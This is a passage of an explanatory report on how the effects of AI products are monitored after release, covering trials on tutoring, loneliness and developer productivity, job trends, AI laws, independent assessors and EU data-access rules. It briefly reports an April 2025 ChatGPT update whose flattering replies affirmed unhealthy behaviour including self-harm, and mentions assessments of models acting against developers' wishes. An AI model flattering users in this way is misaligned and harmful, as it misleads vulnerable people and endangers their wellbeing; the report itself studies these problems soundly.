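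The trial took place in one school and measured effects after a few hours of practice. It was also small compared with the studies that end an evidence lag. Assuming the usual similarity between classmates, a trial of about fifty classes in three groups could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.4 SD, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for pupils' earlier grades. Still, Bastani and colleagues ran it within a year or so of ChatGPT's arrival, while American education officials took two decades to do the same for school software. The trial also compared two designs of the same product, which gives teachers a result they can act on.

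### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial on chatbots and loneliness, published in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, practical or on any subject. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

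The type of chatbot made little consistent difference. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The result that drew the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more, which is the same weakness that the surveys of screen time have.

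Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one makes people lonelier. It was also too small to detect effects of the size found for social media. With about 327 people on each side, a comparison between typing and one of the voices had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.22 SD, while leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's mood by 0.06 SD.

Users' complaints can give an earlier warning than a trial. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported on it. They also report that OpenAI's pre-release tests reportedly missed a problem with an April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which gave responses so flattering that they affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Like reports on medicines, forum posts are a reason to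 investigate, but they can't show how many people a problem affects, since a ChatGPT user who stops seeing friends, for example, may never post about it.

### Software developers, with and without AI

METR has run the longest series of trials on AI at work, and they show how quickly a good trial design can stop working. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises the first trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. With early-2025 tools, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

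METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) warned that the results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

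| Trial | Comparison | Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | AI allowed or not | 19% more time with AI | 2% to 39% more |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | AI allowed or not | 18% less time with AI | 38% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | AI allowed or not | 4% less time with AI | 15% less to 9% more |
| November 2026 pilot | Newer AI model or older one | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model | |

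Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves five hours on four of them and nothing on the rest. The true saving is 20%. If she holds back three of the four tasks that AI would speed up, the trial covers only seven tasks and measures a saving of about 7%. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up for this reason, though it calls the data very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is.

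In November 2026 METR tried a different design in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants did the same task, making a program that trains an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But because the comparison group used a slightly older AI, the pilot can measure the improvement from one model to the next, but not how much AI has changed developers' productivity since 2022.

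Faster coding also doesn't mean that a company produces more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output and employment changed less than that gain would suggest. With AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, the delay moved to code review, which took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

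This is the same kind of natural experiment as Facebook's launch at one college after another, and it arrived while firms were still adopting the tools. It has a familiar weakness, which is that firms choose when to adopt. A firm that adopts AI agents in a month with a lot of new work would show a rise in activity even if the agents had no effect.

### Jobs and the missing comparison group

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that American white-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. They named AI only as a possible cause. Employers had mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

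The trend serves as the comparison group because no one can observe an America without AI, but it can easily mislead. Suppose a country had 50 million office jobs in 2019 and the number had been growing by 1.5% a year. The trend predicts about 55.5 million jobs in 2026. If growth would have slowed to 1.1% a year anyway, perhaps because fewer people were reaching working age, the right prediction is about 54 million. That small slowdown would leave the country 1.5 million jobs below the trend even if AI had no effect.

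Other things besides AI changed too. Companies that hired heavily in 2021 had reasons to stop, and interest rates rose sharply before most firms had tried a chatbot. Other jobs kept growing, which is evidence against a general slump, but a rise in interest rates can hurt software companies much more than hospitals.

Studying individual firms gives more detail but doesn't remove the problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as AI agents spread through it. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise when they hired. Other companies may well do the same, but Anthropic sells AI and has reorganised its work around it, so it is very unlike a typical employer.

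Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would also miss part of the effect on jobs. If an accountancy firm uses AI to cut its prices, a rival that doesn't use AI may lose clients and stop hiring, and comparing the two would make AI look better for employment than it is. The comparison can also make AI look worse than it is, if cheaper accounts let small businesses expand and hire. These spillovers can reach the whole economy, so even a lottery deciding which firms get AI could not capture all of them.

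Asking workers doesn't settle the question either. In Anthropic's survey, 10% of users thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. These are forecasts by people who use AI a lot, and most of them may be wrong about their colleagues.

### What the law requires after release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence on how a released product is used and how it affects people and institutions. Several laws now require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to do some of this monitoring.

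| Law | Applies from | What a company must do after release | Covers gradual effects on society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Partly, but companies have wide discretion |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents, publish and follow a safety framework | No |
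| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours, publish and follow a safety framework | No |

The European law goes furthest. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which could cover a generation of pupils who learn less. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It lists four risks that they must always examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation of people. Under the Code, companies should also look for other risks and monitor models after release. They could include loneliness or lost skills among those risks, but the Code doesn't require them to.

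The Act also requires providers to monitor the performance of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or grades exams, throughout the systems' lifetime. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems until as late as December 2027. The monitoring duty concerns whether a system works properly and whether it violates anyone's rights, so an exam grader could pass every check while teachers gradually got out of the habit of reading essays.

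The two American laws cover catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report events such as deaths that result from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. The New York law closely follows the Californian one.

Incident rules are worth having because legislators can define a severe incident and companies can recognise one. But a rise of 0.05 standard deviations in teenagers' depression scores would never trigger a report under either American law, because no single case would look unusual. Like the heart attacks among people taking Vioxx, the rise would be detectable only with a comparison group, and none of the AI laws requires developers to compare their users with similar people who don't use their products.

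### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the two companies went further than the law requires and gave outsiders access to their internal work. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

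In its first large assessment under this kind of access, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks a small team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

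Much of the evidence for this is secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That is much better than silence, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. But other researchers can't check the analysis the way outsiders checked Merck's once the FDA had published the full data on Vioxx.

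The assessors' expertise is in the models and the companies' safeguards. METR's work at Anthropic that autumn covered the pace of AI research and the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. This work is very important, but it doesn't measure whether Claude's users are learning more or sleeping worse. The same kind of access could in principle support a study of users, since an assessor who can read staff surveys and internal test results could also read any internal research the company has on wellbeing.

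### The causes of delay, applied to AI

The biggest cause of delay in the earlier cases was that nobody had a duty to measure, and that is only slightly less true of AI. Companies must monitor for severe incidents, and Europe may interpret its rules more broadly. But most of the evidence on ordinary effects comes from companies that chose to publish it and could stop, as Meta stopped Project Mercury. METR also ran its developer trials voluntarily and need not continue them.

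Companies' control of their data has also been less of an obstacle to studying AI so far than it was to studying social media. Facebook opened to the public in 2006, and a decade later outsiders were still working out how long people spent on it. By contrast, Anthropic ran a pilot that let outsiders study Claude conversations within a few years of Claude's release. But the pilot involved three groups, and Anthropic found it slow and expensive to run. Chatbot conversations are also more private than the public posts that Meta's CrowdTangle tracked, so AI companies have a better reason to withhold them than Meta had when it closed the tool.

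The loss of a comparison group is a stronger cause for AI than it was for earlier technologies. If four in five teenagers in a trial's comparison group use chatbots anyway, the gap in use between the groups is at most 20 percentage points, and the trial needs at least 25 times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would take about 9,800 people per group instead of 390. The billions of people who don't use AI make a poor comparison group, because an estimated 3.7 billion of them don't use the internet at all and differ from British teenagers in almost every way. A study can also lose its comparison group because people who are used to a tool won't give it up, even for pay, as METR found.

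Trials can still avoid the problem by assigning people to different versions of AI, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two chatbots, but then they don't measure the effect of AI as a whole. A trial that compares two chatbots would be little help to a parent deciding whether a ten-year-old should use one at all.

Some effects of AI use will still take years to appear, even when the use itself is logged. A twelve-year-old who lets a chatbot write her essays this year will not apply for a job for at least six years. Researchers can measure her writing next summer, but they can only guess from the result how she will do as an adult.

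Measures of exposure are much better. Mansfield and colleagues complain that total hours hide the difference between one use and another. Logs of conversations could address this because they record what a person asked for and what the AI replied. But each company sees only its own part of a person's use. Someone who leaves ChatGPT, for example, may have moved to Claude. More importantly, the logs don't record outcomes such as exam results or a diagnosis of depression, and current privacy rules stop outside researchers from linking the logs to those outcomes.

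Of the reasons that effects go unmeasured, the speed of change has grown the most. The British consortium estimates that a research project takes four years or longer, so one begun at ChatGPT's launch would be reporting about now, on a chatbot that OpenAI replaced long ago. METR published its first trial within weeks of collecting the last data, but by the following February it believed the result was out of date for the same kind of developer. A new model can also change what people use AI for, so researchers can learn little about agents that do the work from a study of chatbots that answer questions.

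Frequent releases do let researchers compare the weeks before and after a new model comes out. METR did this with a sample of conversations from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its preliminary results suggest that newer models save people more time. The time savings are based on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. Those estimates correlated with the times that developers had recorded in an earlier study, but they could correlate well even if every estimate were 30% too high.

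## How AI's effects could be monitored from the start

No single organisation holds all the information needed to follow an AI product's effects. Stein and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort this information into three kinds and want governments to connect them. Model integration and usage data show which products run on a given model and how heavily people use them. Application usage data show what people do with those products. Impact and incident data show what happens as a result.

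Suppose a country's schools use an AI program that comments on essays, and exam results fall one June. With Stein and colleagues' three kinds of data, a ministry could see that the program had switched to a new model in March and that teachers had then stopped editing its comments. Those changes might explain the fall. But results may have fallen just as much in schools that never bought the program, and the data don't cover those schools. In most of the earlier cases, researchers lost the chance to measure people without the technology, so a plan for monitoring AI should begin by measuring people who don't use it.

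### Baselines and staggered release

Researchers can no longer measure British teenagers as they were before chatbots, but they can still measure them before next year's products arrive. A school system that plans to buy an AI tutor can test pupils' unaided maths and writing beforehand, ideally in two successive years, so that researchers can see which way scores were already moving. Australia's regulator had time for only one survey before its under-16 rule. Many school systems already run suitable tests. Measuring mood and loneliness requires a survey, but that can be inexpensive. Wellcome's projects on the British ban cost about £31 per young person.

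Pupils measured for such a baseline would already be using ChatGPT at home, so a later comparison would show only what the tutor adds to that. The 2007 trial of American school software had the same limitation, because its classrooms already had computers.

A ministry or company can create a comparison group by releasing an AI product in random order. Peru did this with laptops, and Facebook came close to doing so unintentionally when it opened to one college after another. The order should be randomized by whole schools or towns, because pupils in the same class will share a chatbot. This method can detect only effects that appear before the last group gets the product. If everyone has it after three months, researchers can measure a change in homework marks but not a loss of writing skill that takes two years to appear.

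A lottery makes some people wait for something that could be useful, and how much that matters depends on what is known about its effects. If an AI tutor raises scores by 0.1 SD a year, schools that wait a year lose 0.1 SD, and if it lowers scores by the same amount, they avoid that loss. When nobody knows which is true, waiting does little harm on average. When small trials already point to a benefit, the wait should be shorter.

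A ministry that can train teachers in only 200 schools a year has to make the others wait, so choosing the 200 at random adds no delay. A company whose rival is launching the same week has much more to lose by delaying, and few companies are likely to stagger a release for research unless a customer or regulator insists.

### Inviting people by lottery

After a product goes on sale, researchers can still use an encouragement design, for example by offering a free subscription or a training session to people chosen at random. They then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not those people used the product.

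Suppose 60% of the invited pupils use an AI tutor, against 40% of the rest, and the invited group's average exam score is 0.02 SD higher. The invitation changed what 20% of pupils did. If it affected scores only by getting pupils to use the tutor, those 20% must account for the whole difference:

0.02 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 SD

Both groups include the 40% who would have used the tutor anyway and the 40% who would ignore it regardless, so neither affects the difference between the groups.

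The calculation assumes that invitations are assigned at random, that no pupil uses the tutor less because of one, and that an invitation affects scores only through use of the tutor. If the email also reminds some pupils to revise and that alone raises the average by 0.005 SD, the estimate becomes 0.125 SD, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies any such error by five. The calculation also assumes that inviting some pupils doesn't affect the others. If invited pupils share the tutor's explanations with uninvited friends, the tutor will look less useful than it is.

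Even if all of this holds, the 0.10 SD applies only to pupils who used the tutor because of the invitation. A boy who already talks to a chatbot for three hours a night would do so without an invitation, so the trial does not measure the chatbot's effect on him. This is a serious gap if heavy users are the ones at risk.

The trial also has to be large, and the required size grows quickly as the tool spreads. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations.

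| Use among the invited | Use among the rest | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,600 |
| 60% | 40% | 39,000 |
| 80% | 70% | 160,000 |
| 95% | 90% | 630,000 |

Paying 78,000 people $25 each to answer questionnaires would cost about $2 million. If the outcome is the score on an exam that every pupil takes anyway, the researchers only have to pay for the invitations.

By the last row, the design is no longer practical, and researchers can only compare versions of the product or individual settings, such as whether a chatbot suggests a break after an hour.

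### Reports from the public

The people who use a product are the cheapest source of early warning. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to collect their reports. Under its proposal, anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience with it. An administrator, which may be the developer, a customer or an outside body, decides in advance what pattern would make it act and pools the reports over time.

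One example is a hospital whose doctors use an AI scribe to write up appointments and report its mistakes. If the reports showed that the scribe often makes errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital would tell the company that supplies it and warn its own staff.

Pooling reports matters because handling each one separately can leave wider problems unaddressed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from them. The American vaccine reporting system, by contrast, is used to look for conditions that people report unusually often after a given vaccine. Its pooled reports later helped to show that younger men faced the extra risk of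 heart inflammation after Covid vaccination.

OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too flattering within about a week, after users complained online. The complaints spread because the examples were funny or alarming. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. They concede that the delusions were probably harder to fix than a bad update. Still, a formal system would collect both kinds of report, whether or not they went viral.

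The administrator has to guard against false alarms. If it tests each week's reports separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one in a year even if nothing is wrong. Statistical methods for repeated testing can hold the total risk at a chosen level, and Dai and colleagues used one in a proposed system for detecting discrimination in bank loans. These methods need more reports to detect a real problem.

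These methods don't help if the reports are misleading. People may organise to flood the system with complaints, as they do with online reviews, and many who have a bad experience will never hear that they can report it. Unlike a drug regulator, an AI developer knows how many people used the product and can work out reports per million users, but it still doesn't know what share of problems people report.

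Reports are worst at picking up slow and unnoticed effects. The Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot, for example, would have had nothing to report, because they hadn't noticed they were learning less.

### Registries of harm

Orben and Matias want public registries that cover digital products in general. According to the University of Cambridge, they also suggest adding information on technology's involvement to existing records, such as death records and databases of domestic violence. These records would cover people who can't report for themselves. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how, after Molly Russell died, technology companies took years to give a coroner's court data about her last months, even though her father had her phone.

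Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, is interested in running a "bad if true" list, which would record early evidence of severe but unconfirmed harms. Each item would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Scientists could use the list to choose what to study and to justify grant applications.

A list of unproven harms could easily start a panic. Newspapers might report that an app is "on the list" as though that were a finding, despite the list's name. Consumer Reports argues that pooling evidence would make people less likely to rush to conclusions after a single study. That seems plausible for scientists but less so for newspapers. Printing the number of users and the strength of the evidence beside each entry would help a little.

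Existing AI registries mostly collect news events. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford University's count of AI incidents, which rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as a sign that products are spreading faster than anyone can check them. But the number of users and journalists' interest also grew, so the count doesn't show whether AI became more or less dangerous per user.

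### Access to company data

Reports show that something may be wrong, but researchers often need the company's own records to find out how common it is. Europe has the most ambitious law on access to such data, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 40 requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". These include harm to minors and serious harm to people's mental well-being (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

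Researchers have been able to ask companies for public data, such as visible posts, since 2023. For private data, they had to wait for detailed rules and an application portal, which opened in October 2025. Applicants must work at a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, have a secure place to keep the data, and give a reason for each item they request. Applications are decided by the regulator in the country where the company has its European base, usually Ireland.

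On the day the portal opened, researchers at two Dutch universities applied for TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. In February 2026 the Irish regulator refused, because the application failed five of the seven conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the experience in *If at first you don't succeed*. They had failed even to prove that they worked at a university, because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority that made the decision. They had treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure, and they now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They don't think the requirements are absurd, given how sensitive the data are, but the requirements clearly favour rich universities.

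By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers, mostly for social media data, though some concerned AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No one had yet received data. Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to notes on a conference talk by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The count may have changed since, but this is little progress for nearly eleven months.

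Access to public data depends on the company. X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, Bruns reports from another talk. The Commission has fined X, partly because it found that charging for access unlawfully restricts research, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*. So the law is being enforced to some extent, at least for public data.

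Researchers who apply for private data must specify what they need without having seen what exists. *Puppets or partners* (2026) argues that they may not know enough to be so precise. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but these have been superficial so far. Researchers have also asked for the results of the tests that platforms constantly run on their own features. These would be the most valuable records, because platforms choose at random which users see which version.

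#### Whether Article 40 reaches AI

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI must meet extra duties by January 2027. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists effects on minors and mental well-being among the risks OpenAI must assess. This suggests a researcher could ask for data on teenagers who rely on ChatGPT for company.

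The Next Web doubts it, arguing that a teenager's dependency on a chatbot isn't clearly a search risk. That's reasonable, since a girl who tells ChatGPT about her day isn't searching for anything. But the law covers risks from how people use a service as well as from its design, and the Commission says its powers extend to related systems. Nobody will know until someone applies and a regulator, or more likely a court, decides.

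Article 40 also doesn't cover smaller products. A companion app used by five million European teenagers could do more harm than a search engine used by fifty million adults, but the app's maker would not have to give researchers any data. Extending the duty to every company would protect the large ones from competition. If compliance costs €2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with €10 billion and 20% for a start-up with €10 million. A fairer rule would base the duty on the number of children using a product as well as on total users. A public body would run the surveys, so a small company would only have to keep basic records and hand them over.

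Britain has no equivalent in operation. A taskforce that Orben co-chaired reported in September 2026 that researchers there still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

Even with full access to ChatGPT's records, researchers would need users' permission to link their conversations to questionnaires or medical records. Few families in the Australian study agreed to similar requests, and people will probably be at least as reluctant to share their chatbot conversations. Those who agree may be unusual, so a linked sample is better for studying how an effect works than for estimating how common it is.

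### How much proof before testing a remedy

All these methods take time, and Orben and Matias think governments wait too long. Officials often want proof that a product causes harm before they let anyone test a fix. Under what the two call "minimum viable evidence", tests of fixes would begin while other researchers were still measuring the harm. A panel of the public, affected communities or scientists would decide how much evidence was enough. If a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests, the panel would require less evidence.

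A trial can be justified on weaker evidence of harm than a ban because it costs much less. Suppose a remedy would save £20 million if a suspected harm is real. A £5 million trial of the remedy is worth running if the chance that the harm is real is above 25%. A ban that costs users £15 million in lost benefits is worthwhile only if that chance is above 75%.

A company's silence about its results can be weak evidence that its product is harmful. Suppose one product in five is harmful, and companies hide harmful results 90% of the time. Suppose they also keep harmless results private 60% of the time, because their lawyers dislike publishing anything. Out of 100 products, 18 harmful and 48 harmless ones would have hidden results, so the chance that a product with hidden results is harmful would be 18 in 66, or 27%, compared with 20% for all products. In this example, the silence is enough to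 justify the trial but nowhere near enough to justify the ban.

Those percentages are invented, and if a company hides nearly everything for legal reasons, hiding one more study reveals almost nothing. The better argument for the rule is that it changes incentives. Meta lost little by keeping the Project Mercury pilot private, but publishing would have looked more attractive if secrecy had led to earlier trials of changes to Instagram.

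A trial with a comparison group is one of the few things that can end a panic. This matters because critics will say that lower thresholds license panic, and Orben's work on the history of radio and television gives them some support. The Bradford trial is a good model because it is going ahead while researchers still disagree about the harm. Australia's rule covered every child on the same day, and a minister under pressure could do the same with chatbots and describe it as gathering evidence, though it wouldn't be a real test. A panel could prevent this by approving only remedies that come with a comparison group and an end date.

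The trials should also measure what people lose when their use of AI is limited. Less time with a companion chatbot might help a teenager who is neglecting her friends but hurt one who has none.

### Watching each age group separately

Most monitoring tracks averages, but Williams and Scurrell propose dividing users by stage of life. If teenagers are a tenth of users and their sessions get 30% longer while everyone else's stay the same, the average rises by only 3%, which is easy to miss. A long session may also be healthy for an adult learning Portuguese but a warning sign in a 14-year-old.

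One plan has outside evaluators test a product with simulated users, including simulated children and old people. Specialists such as child psychologists investigate the results. After release, the evaluators compare real use with what is normal for each age group, looking for growing dependence or for chatbots replacing human company. A serious case involving a vulnerable person goes to regulators at once, while a large number of minor complaints may not.

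Williams and Scurrell's attention to old people may be the most useful part of their work. They name five factors that make people vulnerable, including poor understanding of what the system is and the power to make costly decisions. Four of the five are high among people over 65, more factors than in any other age group, yet Williams and Scurrell find almost no protections written for them. For example, a 78-year-old can't always tell a cloned voice from her grandson's, and unlike a child, she can empty her bank account.

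The plan is weaker at showing what causes a change. Data from 14-year-olds in 2027 would describe teenagers who already have chatbots, so it isn't a true baseline. This monitoring would catch a sudden change after an update but could miss harm that had been there all along. Williams and Scurrell admit that it remains hard to separate AI's effects from everything else in people's lives, and that today's teenagers may differ from earlier ones for other reasons. They also treat as a hypothesis their claim that young people are losing skills they are still learning.

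The evaluators would also need to know users' ages. Companies often don't have this information, and checking it means collecting more personal data. Combining this plan with an invitation lottery within each age group would help establish cause and effect, but it would require a full-sized trial for every group.

### Who would pay and who could act

Charities have paid for much of the independent monitoring so far, and the projects they fund tend to disappear. The non-profit Mozilla funded a study in which volunteers reported YouTube videos they regretted watching. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking the pay of delivery drivers, no longer exists. Governments could pay, but the US government never came close to spending as much on research as President Clinton's advisers asked for.

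Making companies pay is fairer, provided they don't choose the researchers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest services already pay the European Commission an annual fee for supervising them. A similar fee could fund baselines and invitation trials, with a public research council choosing the teams. The fee would rise with the number of users, which would also spare small companies. Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, but a $2 million trial spread over 100 million users would cost two cents each.

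Finding someone to act on the results is harder. The developer can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but it can also do nothing. Mozilla's volunteers found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted watching, but YouTube never confirmed changing anything in response. The European Commission can fine a designated company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and order it to change its practices, but can block a service only in extreme circumstances. No regulator has a clear duty to respond if a trial finds that a popular chatbot lowers pupils' exam scores by 0.05 standard deviations.

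In schools and hospitals, the most promising way to monitor AI's effects may be for customers to require it in their contracts. A district buying an AI tutor could randomly choose half its schools to use it for the first year, and agree to renew only if those schools do at least as well as the others on an exam that pupils sit without AI. The district would have to be large or run the trial jointly with its neighbours, since a trial in 20 schools could easily miss an effect that matters. The company would know the terms before the first lesson, and the results would go to the people deciding whether to renew.
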